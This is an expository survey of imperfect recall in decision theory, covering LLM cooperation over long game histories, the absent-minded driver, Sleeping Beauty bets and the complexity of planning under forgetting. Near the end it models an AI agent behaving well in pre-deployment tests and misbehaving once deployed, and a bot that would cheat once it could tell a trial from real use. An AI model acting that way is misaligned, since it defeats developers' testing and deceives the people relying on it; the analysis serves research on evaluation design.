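The rise in cooperation from no visible rounds to one fits the theory, because a player who sees no past rounds cannot reward or punish. Incentives alone do not explain the later decline, since a player who sees 80 rounds could ignore 79 of them. Liu and colleagues count a decline in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. Some of these declines were small. In the trust game, Mistral-7B's cooperation fell only from 37.8 per cent with two rounds visible to 34.8 per cent with 80. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95 per cent or more.

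Liu and colleagues suggest that one stray defection provokes retaliation, and that with a long record, models continue to see both for many rounds. To test whether the record's content matters apart from its length, they gave models in the trust game an 80-round history in which all but the last two rounds were invented and showed mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, so the record's length alone does not explain the decline in cooperation.

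Written reasoning often made the decline worse. In the most extreme case, with 80 rounds visible, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round when it gave only its decision, but in 6.9 per cent of rounds when it reasoned first. Liu and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits, taken from the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rose from 50.3 to 99.9 per cent in that game, and also rose in the other three. This is weaker evidence that the style of reasoning matters, because 98 per cent of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate.

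When players had unequal memories, those who saw 80 past rounds cooperated less than those who saw two. The gap was 28 percentage points for Llama-4-Scout in the trust game. In the three-player public goods game, adding players with long memories lowered the group's total payoff.

Each setting was run only three times, so some of the averages are uncertain. For GPT-OSS-120B in the traveller's dilemma with 40 rounds visible, the average was 34.2 per cent and the standard deviation was 46.6 points. The models date from 2023 to 2025 and are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. In the prisoner's dilemma, five of the seven models showed no decline.

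Liu and colleagues test truncation and leave summaries to future work. A summary could make a grudge last much longer than a window of 80 rounds if the line "the other player defected" were kept each time the program compacted the history. It could also remove the grudge at the first compaction if the summariser left out a single defection as too minor.

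## The absent-minded driver: why a forgetful agent may abandon its best plan

Forgetting can cause trouble for an agent even when no other player is involved. An agent that loses track of how far it has got may make the best possible plan and then, when it has to act, calculate that a different action would be better. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) showed this in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* with the example of an absent-minded driver, which economists and philosophers still argue about.

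### The plan made in the bar

A man sits in a bar, planning his drive home along a motorway. His exit is the second one, and taking it is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, which is worth 0. If he passes both, he has to spend the night at a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another. He knows he will forget, but he can't leave himself a note.

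A fixed rule makes the driver do the same thing at both exits. Always exiting gives him 0 and always driving on gives him 1. To get home he would have to drive on once and then exit, which no fixed rule allows. If he tosses a coin at each exit, he gets home a quarter of the time and averages 1.25.

A biased coin is slightly better. Let *p* be the probability that he continues when he reaches an exit. He ends up at the motel with probability *p*² and at home with probability *p*(1 − *p*), so his expected payoff is

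*p*² + 4*p*(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3*p*².

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6*p*, so the payoff is highest at *p* = 2/3, where it is 4/3. His ex ante optimal plan is therefore to exit with probability 1/3 at each intersection.

A lone decision maker rarely gains by acting at random. Piccione and Rubinstein give a proof, which goes back to the mathematician John Isbell in 1957, that this can happen only with absent-mindedness. In every other decision problem, some fixed plan does at least as well as any random one, even if the agent forgets in other ways.

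### Why he changes his mind

Suppose the driver makes 300 trips with this plan. He reaches the first exit 300 times and the second 200 times. Of these 500 arrivals, 300 are at the first exit, so each time he reaches an exit, he should believe with probability 3/5 that it is the first.

He now reconsiders, and asks which *p* would be best at this exit and any later one. If he is at the first exit, the answer to what he can expect is the same as in the bar, 4*p* − 3*p*². If he is at the second, he gets 4 for exiting and 1 for continuing, or 4 − 3*p* on average. Weighting the two cases by his beliefs gives

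0.6(4*p* − 3*p*²) + 0.4(4 − 3*p*) = 1.6 + 1.2*p* − 1.8*p*².

His expected payoff is highest at *p* = 1/3, where it is 1.8. His original plan gives only 1.6, so he now wants to exit with probability 2/3 instead of 1/3. His preferences haven't changed, and he has learned nothing, because he always knew he would reach an exit.

If he reasons this way at both exits, he averages only 1, the same as if he never exited. The new plan looks good because the calculation assumes that he reaches the second exit on 200 trips out of 300, as he would under the old plan. If he followed the new plan, he would reach it on only 100.

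A driver who noticed this might revise again. If he thinks he has been continuing with probability 1/3, his best choice becomes 1/2. From 1/2 it becomes 5/12, and the revisions eventually settle at 4/9. Continuing with probability 4/9 is the only time-consistent rule, meaning the only one he would not want to change on reaching an exit. But its expected payoff is 96/81, or about 1.19, compared with 1.33 for the plan he made in the bar.

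The conflict is starker if the driver can't randomise. His best plan is then to keep driving, for a payoff of 1. When he reaches an exit while following this plan, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting is worth 2 on average. But if he is the kind of driver who exits, he would never reach the second exit, so he must be at the first and should drive on. If he decides to drive on, the two exits become equally likely again, and exiting looks better.

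### How the odds can change without any news

Even a driver who sticks to his plan values the trip at 4/3 in the bar and at 1.6 when he reaches an exit. Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern pointed out that in the bar he would be just as happy to take a payoff of 4/3 as to make the trip, but at an exit he would refuse that offer.

*The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) explains this with a passenger who has no control over the car. The car leaves the road at each of two exits with probability one half, and the passenger can't tell the exits apart. At the start, the car has a 1/4 chance of passing both. At an exit, the passenger is twice as likely to be at the first as at the second, so the chance is 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. Suppose a ticket costs $30 and pays $100 if the car passes both exits. Buying it at the start loses $5 on average, but buying it at an exit gains $3.33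 on average.

Both figures are correct because they apply to different purchases. A passenger who buys at every exit has one ticket if the car leaves at the first exit and two if it goes further. Half the time he loses $30, a quarter of the time he loses $60, and a quarter of the time he makes $140, for an average profit of $5 per trip. He makes a profit on average because he has more tickets on the trips that can win.

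The driver's two values differ for the same reason. Over 300 trips he earns 400 points, or 4/3 per trip. The value of 1.6 is an average over the 500 times he reaches an exit, so it counts trips that reach the second exit twice, and only those trips earn him anything. The change in value is therefore not in itself a mistake, and the dispute is about how he should act on it.

### How much the driver controls

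Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, concluded that there is no paradox. They argued that the driver can decide only what to do at the exit where he is, so he should take his behaviour at the other exit as given and ask whether he could improve on his current action.

If he expects to follow his original plan at the other exit, exiting now is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing from the first exit takes him to the second, where the plan gives him an expected 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. Continuing from the second exit gives him 1. Continuing now is therefore worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. The two actions are equally good, so he has no reason to depart from his biased coin.

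No other rule passes this test. If he continues with probability *p* at the other exit, exiting here is worth 4*p*/(1 + *p*) and continuing is worth (4 − 2*p*)/(1 + *p*). He prefers to continue when *p* is below 2/3 and to exit when it is above. For example, under the rule that exits with probability 5/9, continuing is worth 2.15 and exiting 1.23.

The value of continuing minus the value of exiting, multiplied by the average number of exits the driver reaches, 1 + *p*, equals 4 − 6*p*, the slope of the payoff he calculated in the bar. The slope is zero at the best plan, so the two actions must be equally good there, which is why the plan passes. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, prove that the same relation holds in every decision problem with a single forgetful agent.

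This reply doesn't help a driver who can't randomise. If his plan is to keep driving, exiting this once is worth 2 instead of 1. If his plan is to exit, he must be at the first exit, and continuing this once is worth 4 instead of 0. He therefore has a reason to deviate from either plan, and Piccione and Rubinstein think the paradox is strongest in this version.

Itzhak Gilboa treated the driver as two separate agents, with chance deciding which of them meets the first exit. If one continues with probability *p* and the other with probability *q*, their average payoff is 2*p* + 2*q* − 3*pq*. When *q* is 2/3, this doesn't depend on *p*, so two agents who both continue with probability 2/3 are in equilibrium. This is the only equilibrium in which both agents behave alike. In another, one agent always exits and the other always continues, for an average payoff of 2. Two people could agree on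 that in advance, but a single driver can't use it because he doesn't know which of the two agents he is. This suggests that Gilboa's game is a different problem from the driver's.

Halpern assumed that the driver reconsiders his plan only at the first exit he reaches. The driver then knows where he is when he reconsiders, so his calculation is the same as in the bar and he keeps his plan. In defense of this assumption, one could argue that a driver who wanted to change his plan would have done so at the first opportunity. Piccione and Rubinstein object that a driver who reconsiders and is content with his plan could be at either exit. In a later paper, *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, Halpern and Pass had players commit to their strategies before the game, which rules out reconsidering.

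In *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall*, Battigalli (1997) argues that a plan tells an agent both what to do and what to expect of itself at other times. If the agent changed its plan now, its later self would see nothing unusual and would assume the old plan was still in force. An agent reviewing its plan should therefore expect to follow it at every later point the plan can lead to. Battigalli proves that every optimal plan passes a test based on this idea, though some inferior plans pass too.

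The proofs assume that confusion between two decision points is mutual, so if an agent could mistake the second exit for the first, it could also mistake the first for the second. People's memory may not work like that. A driver might recognise the first exit with certainty, but be unsure at the second whether he has already passed one. Board's *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* gives an example of this one-sided confusion in which the best plan fails the test.

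The approach also extends to games with several players. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, prove that every finite game has an equilibrium if each player treats its actions at other moments as fixed. This includes games like the penalty kick, which has no equilibrium of the usual kind. If the shooter tosses a coin for each of her two choices, she can't do better by changing only one of them. Against a goalkeeper who jumps at random, she would score more often by always choosing the same side, but that requires changing both choices at once.

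### Why no reading is compulsory

In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein accept that each of these assumptions removes the conflict, but deny that the driver has to make any of them. Aumann and his colleagues had called it mysterious that a driver could control what he does at an exit other than the one he is at. Piccione and Rubinstein find it equally mysterious that he could change his mind now without treating this as evidence of what he will do at an identical exit later. They answer Battigalli with the example of an officer who can't describe the enemy's position to the artillery but can still send an order to open fire. Similarly, a person might forget a detailed report but remember the decision it led to.

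They also imagine that the driver carries a program that works out the rational rule at each exit. He can then type Y to follow the rule, or N to erase the program and use some other fixed probability of continuing from then on. Suppose the rule is to continue with probability 2/3 and the alternative is 1/3. If he believes that he typed Y at any earlier exit, his expected payoff is 1.8 from typing N and only 1.6 from typing Y. Y is always the right answer only if the rule is to continue with probability 4/9.

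A driver who would type N would see the question only once, at the first exit, because N erases the program. He could then infer that he was at the first exit, where he should type Y. The case for changing the rule therefore depends on his assuming that he wouldn't have changed it at an earlier exit, even though he had the same reasons to change it there.

How much a software agent controls is partly a question of fact. An agent that can rewrite the instructions its later runs will read controls its later choices. But it could also write "first exit passed" there, and then it would no longer be absent-minded. If it can't write anything that its later runs will read, Aumann and his colleagues' assumption fits better. The developer who sets the agent's rule beforehand is like the man in the bar, and Piccione and Rubinstein agree that somebody who can commit to the ex ante optimal plan should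 do so.

### Two ways to form beliefs after forgetting

The driver arrived at the probability 3/5 by taking the probability of being at a given point to be the long-run share of visits that occur there. Piccione and Rubinstein call such beliefs consistent, and philosophers call the method generalised thirding.

In another method, the agent keeps the probability it initially gave each complete course of events and divides it equally among the visits in that course. Piccione and Rubinstein call this Z-consistency, and Tewolde and colleagues call it generalised double halving.

 

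If the driver tosses a fair coin at each exit, he leaves at the first exit half the time and meets both exits the other half. Counting visits, he is at the first exit with probability 2/3. The other method divides the probability of each trip equally among the exits he meets, which gives 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. The paradox arises under either method. With the original plan of *p* = 2/3, the second method puts him at the first exit with probability 2/3, and he would want to change *p* to 5/12.

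Piccione and Rubinstein describe a bet that exploits an agent that divides the probability of each course of events equally among the visits it contains. A coin toss decides whether the agent reaches a decision point once or twice, and the agent can't tell the visits apart. It therefore gives probability 1/2 to the single visit and 1/4 to each of the other two. At each visit, someone offers it a bet that wins $1.10 if this is the single visit and loses $1 if it isn't. The bet seems to be worth 0.55 − 0.50 = $0.05, so the agent accepts every time. Half the time it wins $1.10, and half the time it loses $1 twice, for an average loss of $0.45. An agent that gives each of the three possible visits probability 1/3 values the bet at −$0.30 and declines.

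### Matching beliefs to a decision theory

The agent in this example counts only the dollar it could lose now, which assumes that its choices at other visits are fixed. Causal decision theory makes this assumption because it judges an action by what the action would cause. Evidential decision theory judges an action by what the agent should expect if it takes it, including that it makes the same choice whenever it is in the same situation. An evidential agent would therefore count a loss of $2 if there are two visits, value the bet at −$0.45 and decline, even with the beliefs that the bet was meant to exploit.

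Philosophers usually discuss this using the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday and, if the coin landed tails, again on Tuesday, after making her forget Monday. Thirders say she should give heads a probability of 1/3 when she wakes, because a third of all wakings follow heads. Halfers say 1/2, because she already knew she would wake and has learned nothing about the coin.

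Christopher Hitchcock devised a set of bets that makes some halfers lose whatever happens.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on Sunday | −15 | +15 |
| Bet at each waking | +10 | −10, twice |
| Total | −5 | −5 |

Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, added a set of bets that guarantees some thirders a loss. On Sunday, Beauty wins 15 on heads and loses 15 on tails. At each waking, she loses 20 on heads and wins 5 on tails, so she again loses 5 in total either way. Everyone agrees that the Sunday bet is fair, so whether she accepts the whole set depends on how she values the bet she gets on waking.

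| Beauty's view | Value of Hitchcock's waking bet | Value of Briggs's waking bet |
|---|---|---|
| Halfer, causal | 0 | −7.5 |
| Halfer, evidential | −5 | −5 |
| Thirder, causal | −3.3 | −3.3 |
| Thirder, evidential | −10 | 0 |

Where the value is 0, a tiny bonus makes her accept. A set of bets can therefore guarantee a loss for causal halfers and evidential thirders. Briggs proves that no such set exists for causal thirders or evidential halfers, provided that Beauty makes the same choice at every indistinguishable waking. A causal thirder gives more probability to tails because it involves two wakings. An evidential halfer keeps the probability at 1/2 but counts the tails stake twice. Both weight tails by the number of wakings once, while an evidential thirder does so twice and a causal halfer never does.

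The same pairings make the driver stick to his plan. An evidential driver assumes that whatever *p* he chooses now applies at every exit, including any he has passed. If he also leaves the probabilities of complete trips unchanged, he calculates his expected payoff as 4*p* − 3*p*², as he did in the bar. The table shows the result of each combination if he can randomise.

| How he forms beliefs | Decision theory | Chance of continuing | Average payoff per trip |
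|---|---|---|---|
| Counts visits | Causal | 0.667 | 1.333 |
| Divides up complete trips | Evidential | 0.667 | 1.333 |
| Divides up complete trips | Causal | 0.743 | 1.316 |
| Counts visits | Evidential | 0.528 | 1.275 |

The driver's reasoning for exiting with probability 5/9 fits neither theory. He assumes that his new choice will also apply at later exits, as an evidential driver would, but that he followed the old rule at earlier ones.

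### Where the good pairings fall short

A safe pairing lets an agent keep its best plan but doesn't always lead the agent to that plan. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (Conitzer, 2015) gives an example without a coin toss. Beauty wakes three times, remembers nothing of the other wakings, and presses Left or Right each time. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and $100 if she presses it three times.

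Suppose she can't randomise and is sure that she does the same thing on the other two occasions. Pressing Right now raises her payoff from $200 to $300 if she presses Left on both of the others, and from $0 to $100 if she presses Right on both. A causal Beauty therefore presses Right every time and gets $100, while an evidential Beauty presses Left every time and gets $200.

If she can randomise, the best plan is to press Right about 15 per cent of the time, which averages about $221. A causal Beauty following this plan has no reason to leave it. But she also has no reason to leave the plan of always pressing Right, because a single change would cost her $100. Tewolde and colleagues report a general result from Oesterheld and Conitzer that an evidential agent that divides up courses of events never has reason to leave an ex ante optimal plan. If that agent has no reason to leave a plan, neither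 does a causal agent that counts visits, but the converse of each statement is false.

Conitzer proves a stronger result for problems in which each action adds its own amount to the total payoff and doesn't affect later wakings. In these problems, a causal thirder always maximises her ex ante payoff, but a causal halfer sometimes doesn't. The result applies to ordinary bets but not to the driver, because exiting at the first junction prevents him from reaching the second.

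He also warns against using payoffs to decide which beliefs are true. Suppose that the three-waking game has a 99 per cent chance of being played, and that otherwise Beauty gets $100 each time she presses Left. A causal Beauty with the right probabilities presses Right and averages $99. If she swapped the two probabilities, she would press Left and average $201, even though her beliefs would be wrong. In the continuing debate between halving and thirding, *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends halving against Hitchcock's bets by arguing that causal decision theory is unsuitable for the problem.

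Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, extend the causal pairing to agents that others try to predict. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take a closed box alone or together with a visible $1,000. A predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that one. Causal decision theory normally recommends taking both, since the contents are already fixed. But if the agent thinks it is equally likely to be facing the real boxes or to be in the predictor's simulation, its choice may determine whether the money goes in. Taking one box then has an expected advantage of $499,500 (0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000). Cooper and colleagues prove that suitable beliefs of this kind can support the best plan if the behaviour of the predictor, or of anyone else who depends on the agent, varies smoothly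 with the agent's own. If that behaviour can jump, no reasonable rule for forming beliefs always works.

The evidential pairing has a weakness when wakings differ in an irrelevant detail. In *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2015), Conitzer has Beauty wake on both Monday and Tuesday. A coin toss makes Monday's room white or black. A second toss makes Tuesday's room grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. Before the experiment, she can pay 20 for a bet that returns 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay 24 for a bet that returns 33 if Tuesday's room isn't grey. If she accepts every bet, she loses 2 however the coins land.

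When she wakes in a white room, halfers and thirders agree that three cases are equally likely: white then grey, white then black, and black then white. A causal Beauty expects a return of 2/3 × 33 = 22, so she refuses to pay 24. An evidential Beauty reasons that if she accepts here, she would also accept in a black room, because the two situations are symmetrical. She expects to gain 18 in two cases and lose 24 in the other, an average gain of 4, so she accepts. Her mistake is to count the gains from accepting in a black room but not the losses, which occur when the rooms are black then grey, a case she can rule out because she woke in a white room.

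An AI agent that restarts from its notes is more likely to be in this position than in the driver's. The time, the wording of a summary or the latest tool output usually differs between restarts, even if the agent can't tell from any of them whether it has already faced the decision.

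## Which kinds of forgetting break a plan

The absent-minded driver can't tell whether he has already acted. Other agents forget less, either only what they observed or only what they did. An agent that knows it will forget an observation may want to abandon its best plan. Forgetting only its own actions gives an agent no reason to do so, but the agent can still get stuck with a worse plan.

### Why an agent that forgets nothing keeps its plan

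If an agent has perfect recall and fixed preferences, its plan is optimal exactly when the plan is time consistent. Suppose the agent reaches a decision point and finds a better way to continue. Because it will remember having passed this point, it could have included the change in its original plan without affecting what it does in any other course of events, so the original plan was not optimal. For example, if the agent had a 20 per cent chance of reaching the point and the change gains 5 there, the revised plan would have been worth 1 more at the outset.

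The reverse also holds. The agent's first decision comes either at the start or after chance events that it can't influence. The value of its plan is therefore an average of the plan's values at each possible first decision, with weights that the agent can't change. If it can't improve on any of these values, it can't improve on the average.

Perfect recall also lets an agent check its plan one decision at a time. The plan is optimal if the agent could never gain by changing only its action at any one point it might reach. Piccione and Rubinstein call this the "no single improvement" property.

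### Forgetting what one saw

In a simplified version of one of their examples, chance picks L or R with equal probability. The agent sees the result and can either stop for a payoff of 2 or go on. If it goes on, it forgets the result and has to choose l or r. The payoff is then 3 for choosing l after L, 4 for choosing r after R, and 0 for a wrong choice.

| Plan | Payoff after L | Payoff after R | Average |
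|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after L, go on after R and choose r | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Go on after L and choose l, stop after R | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Always stop | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Always go on and choose r | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Always go on and choose l | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Always go on, with a note of what chance picked | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |

Without a note, the agent's best plan is to stop after L, and to go on after R and choose r. But once it has seen L, it would rather go on and choose l, which yields 3, than stop, which yields 2. Its preferences haven't changed, unlike those of an agent whose priorities shift because it discounts two goals at different rates.

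Under the old plan, the agent reaches the second choice only after R, so when it gets there it can infer that chance picked R. If it goes on after L and then follows the old plan, that inference is wrong, and it chooses r and gets 0.

No other plan avoids the conflict. After L the agent wants to go on and choose l, and after R it wants to go on and choose r, but it has to act the same way at both later points. Halpern and Pass observe that if the agent changed its plan after L and remembered the change, it would act differently at two points that it supposedly can't tell apart, so it would have more memory than the model allows.

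The best plan does pass Battigalli's test, which takes later planned choices as given. The plan to go on only after L and then choose l also passes, although it is worth only 2.5. An agent with that plan has no reason to go on after R, because it expects that it would then choose l and get nothing.

A one-bit note removes the problem and raises the value from 3 to 3.5. The note could say "chance picked L" or "choose l", and either would work equally well. The second note illustrates Piccione and Rubinstein's point that an agent may keep a conclusion after losing the reasons for it. But if the payoffs changed before the second choice, an agent with only that note couldn't work out whether the conclusion still held.

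The agent also has to remember its plan. Suppose that r after R yields 3 instead of 4. Going on only after L and going on only after R are then worth 2.5 each. An agent that forgets which of the two it chose can only guess between l and r, which is worth 1.5 on average, so it does better to stop every time and take 2. Halpern and Pass use a similar case to show that an agent can't always recover a forgotten plan by recalculating it. A rule for breaking ties would help, as long as the agent applied the same one each time.

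### Forgetting what one did

The next example involves no chance events. The agent chooses L or R, forgets its choice, and then chooses l or r. It gets 2 for R followed by r, 1 for L followed by l, and 0 for a mismatch. A programming agent might face this problem if it saves data in one of two formats, forgets which one it used, and later has to write the code that reads the data.

Forgetting doesn't harm an agent that plans R and r, because at the second choice it can infer from its plan that it chose R. But an agent that plans L and l may be stuck with that plan, because it can gain only by changing both choices together. At the second choice it assumes that it chose L, so l yields 1 and r yields 0. At the first choice, if it takes the later l as given, L yields 1 and R yields 0.

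Shifting gradually towards the better plan doesn't help either. If the agent chooses R and r with probability *x* each, its expected payoff is 2*x*² + (1 − *x*)², which is below 1 when *x* is between 0 and 2/3.

This is a trap only if the agent can't also settle its second choice when it makes its first. Piccione and Rubinstein's definition of time consistency lets the agent revise all its remaining choices at once. Under that definition, the plan L and l isn't time consistent, because the agent would switch to R and r at the first decision.

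### Forgetting whether one has acted

The driver's case shows that absent-mindedness can break the best plan without any chance event. His best plan involves a coin toss, but a fixed best plan can break too. In another of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, retold here with buttons, an agent presses A or B up to three times. It recognises the third press but can't tell the first from the second. The payoff is 1 for the sequence AAA, 3 for ABB, and 0 for anything else.

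The agent can't plan to press A first and B second. Tossing a fair coin for each of those presses and then always pressing B averages only 0.75, so its best plan is to press A every time. Under this plan, it thinks it is equally likely to be at the first or the second press. Switching to B for the rest of the task would earn 3 at the second press and 0 at the first, or 1.5 on average. But the same reasoning applies at the first press, so the agent would switch there and get nothing.

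### Where optimality and consistency part

For agents that aren't absent-minded, Piccione and Rubinstein give a condition under which the optimal plans are exactly the time-consistent ones. Kline (2005), in *Imperfect recall and the relationships between solution concepts in extensive games*, summarizes this condition as requiring the agent to remember everything it saw but allowing it to forget what it did.

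An agent can work out its own past actions from its plan, but it can't work out what chance did. If two points look alike to the agent and differ only in what it did earlier, a fixed plan can lead to only one of them, so the agent can change its action there without affecting the other. If chance separates the points, the same plan can lead to both, and a change that helps at one may do harm at the other.

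Kline (2002), in *Minimum memory for equivalence between ex ante optimality and time-consistency*, found a weaker condition, called A-loss recall. The agent may also forget what it saw, as long as it has forgotten an action of its own that accounts for the difference. For example, it may forget both which of two routes it took and the view along the way, if the view depended only on the route. Forgetting the weather along the way would violate the condition, because the weather depends on chance. The condition can't be relaxed further, because whenever an agent's forgetting violates it, some set of payoffs makes the optimal and time-consistent plans differ.

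The following case, modelled on one of Kline's examples, lies beyond that limit. Chance again picks L or R. If chance picks L, the agent sees this and can either stop, for a payoff of 2, or continue. If chance picks R, the agent always continues. An agent that continues then chooses l or r without knowing what chance picked. Choosing l gives 3 after L and 0 after R, while choosing r gives 0 after L and 2 after R.

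The only time-consistent plan is to go on after L and choose l. After L this pays 3, the most the agent can get. At the later choice, L and R are equally likely, so l is worth 1.5 on average and r only 1. But judged from the start, this plan averages 1.5, while stopping after L and otherwise choosing r averages 2. An agent following the better plan would want to abandon it on seeing L, to get 3 instead of 2. Kline attributes such conflicts to the agent considering only what remains of the task when it reviews its plan. An agent that has seen L therefore ignores how stopping after L helps in the other half of cases, by letting it know that it reaches the later choice only after R.

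### How hard good plans are to find

With perfect recall, an agent can work backwards from the end and treat each decision separately, so the time needed grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. Forgetting can link these decisions by forcing the agent to use the same rule at several points. To calculate a plan's value, multiply the payoff of each possible course of events by the probabilities of the moves that lead to it, then add the results. When the agent uses one rule at several points, the same probability appears more than once, and the sum becomes a polynomial such as the driver's 4*p* − 3*p*².

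*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how to go the other way and turn a polynomial, such as 2*x*²*y* − 3*xyz* with each variable between 0 and 1, into a decision problem. Chance picks one of the two terms with equal probability. The agent then faces one decision for each factor in that term and says yes or no each time. Because *x* appears twice in the first term, the agent faces that decision twice and can't tell the two occasions apart. If it always says yes, it gets 4 for the first term and −6 for the second, which are the coefficients doubled because each term is picked with probability one half. Otherwise it gets 0. Finding the agent's best plan is the same task as maximising the polynomial.

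In 2023 Tewolde and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a forgetful agent can reach a given payoff. No method can do this quickly in every case unless P equals NP. The result holds even without absent-mindedness, in problems only three moves deep with three actions at each decision.

A logic puzzle shows where the difficulty comes from. The puzzle has a long list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". One condition is picked at random, and the agent is asked whether each of its three letters is true or false, one at a time. The agent sees only the current letter and wins if its answers satisfy the condition. Since it must give the same answer about A in every condition, it can win every time only if one set of answers satisfies the whole list. With 100 letters there are about 10³⁰ sets of answers, and no known method can always avoid an enormous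 search. By contrast, Tewolde and colleagues report that optimal plans can be computed in polynomial time under A-loss recall, so A-loss recall makes plans easier to find as well as keeping them consistent.

Because the best plans can be hard to find, researchers often look for plans that the agent can't improve by changing a single action. For agents that count visits and use causal decision theory, these are the plans where no small shift in probabilities raises the payoff, to a first approximation. A program can search for them by repeatedly adjusting the probabilities in the direction that raises the payoff. In 2024 Tewolde and colleagues listed this search as fast at moderate precision but probably hard at very high precision. With several players, even deciding whether a Nash equilibrium exists is, as far as anyone knows, harder than the problems in NP. This holds even in two-player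 games of pure conflict where one player forgets nothing.

The 2026 paper tested eight methods on 61 problems, with decision trees of up to about 23 million points. Some problems were random trees. In others, an agent searched a network for suitable candidates but had to forget the unsuitable ones for privacy, as in a game of Battleship with no record of the misses. In the rest, a developer tested an agent before deployment, using tests that looked exactly like deployment.

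In a small case, the developer runs a test with probability 4/5 and, if the agent passes, a second one with probability 4/5. Misbehaving in a test ends the process and pays the agent nothing. In deployment it gets 10 for misbehaving and 1 for behaving well. If it behaves well with probability *g* each time and can't remember earlier tests, its expected payoff is

(0.2 + 0.16*g* + 0.64*g*²) × (10 − 9*g*),

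where the first bracket is its chance of reaching deployment. The best *g* is about 0.55, for a payoff of 2.43. But a program that starts from *g* = 0 and moves only uphill stays there with a payoff of 2, because a slight increase in *g* makes things worse.

Tewolde and colleagues compared the commercial program Gurobi, which guarantees the best plan if it finishes, with gradient methods and regret matching. Regret matching keeps a running total, for each action, of how much better that action would have done than the agent's current mix of actions. It then chooses actions in proportion to the positive totals. In the coordination trap, if the agent starts by choosing R and r half the time each, R is worth 1 and L is worth 0.5, so the method moves to the better plan. If the agent starts with R and r at 20 per cent each, R is worth 0.4 and L is worth 0.8, so the method settles on the worse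 plan.

| Method | Problems on which it converged (%) | Problems on which it matched the best value found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 27.9 | 36.1 |
| Gradient descent | 72.1 | 44.3 |
| AMSGrad, an adaptive gradient method | 98.4 | 60.7 |
| Regret matching | 83.6 | 70.5 |
| Regret matching that resets negative totals to zero | 90.2 | 70.5 |

On a testing problem with 13,000 points, Gurobi took more than four minutes to find the best plan, and regret matching took about a second. Gurobi failed to finish within the time limit, usually four hours, on testing problems with more than roughly 100,000 points and on other problems with more than roughly 20,000. AMSGrad converged most often, but Tewolde and colleagues tried 27 settings for it on each problem, while regret matching needs no tuning.

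The faster methods don't guarantee finding the best plan. On one random problem with 42,000 points, Gurobi had found a plan worth 0.69 when its time ran out, compared with 0.65 for the better regret-matching runs and 0.55 for gradient descent. Tewolde and colleagues also constructed a problem in which both kinds of fast method converge to a plan that is arbitrarily worse than the best one.

### What a better memory is worth

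*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) defines the value of recall as an agent's payoff with perfect recall divided by its payoff without it. Perfect recall here restores only information that the agent once had. In one example, a forgetful agent gets 2/3 and an agent with perfect recall gets 3/2, so the value of recall is 2.25. An agent that could also see a hidden chance event would get 2, but the paper doesn't count that extra gain as recall.

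In the example with the one-bit note, the value of recall is 3.5/3, or about 1.17. For the driver it is 3, because with perfect recall he always gets home. In the coordination trap it is 1 if the agent already follows the best plan, but 2 if it is stuck with the worse one. If the agent facing tests could count the tests it had passed, it would behave well until it had passed two and then misbehave. This would raise its average payoff from 2.43 to 6.76 and leave the developer worse off.

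Berker and colleagues prove that when a lone agent follows its best plan, forgetting lowers its payoff only if the task involves chance or the agent is absent-minded, meaning it can't tell whether it has already faced the same decision. There is no limit to how large either loss can be. If a number is drawn at random from a thousand and the agent has to name it after forgetting it, perfect recall would make success a thousand times as likely. An absent-minded agent that has to press A nine times and then B, but can't count its presses, succeeds at most 3.9 per cent of the time.

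A designer with room for only a few notes has to decide which facts to keep. Berker and colleagues prove that choosing the best ones is NP-hard, even if the designer could instantly find the best plan for any set of notes. One difficulty is that facts can be worth much more together than separately. Remembering one digit of a two-digit code raises the chance of guessing the code from 1 to 10 per cent, while remembering both raises it to 100 per cent.

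More recall can't lower the best payoff available to a lone agent, which could always act as if it had forgotten. But when there are other players, more recall can hurt everyone. Berker and colleagues describe a case in which Alice can entrust her money to an investment bot, Bobble, after a free trial in which any cheating ends the arrangement. Suppose Bobble gets 3 from investing honestly and 5 from taking the money. If it can't tell the trial from the real investment and is honest with probability *x* each time, its average payoff is 3*x*² + 5*x*(1 − *x*), which is highest when it is always honest. Alice can therefore trust it. With perfect recall, Bobble would be honest in the trial and then take the money. Alice would foresee this and refuse to invest, leaving both worse off.

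The argument that a lone agent can ignore what it remembers also assumes that it draws correct conclusions from what it notices. This assumption can fail for drivers with one-sided confusion. They would recognise one of the exits if they were at it, so being unsure rules that exit out, but they may not realise this. Board finds that, among such drivers, one with more information may do worse than one with less.

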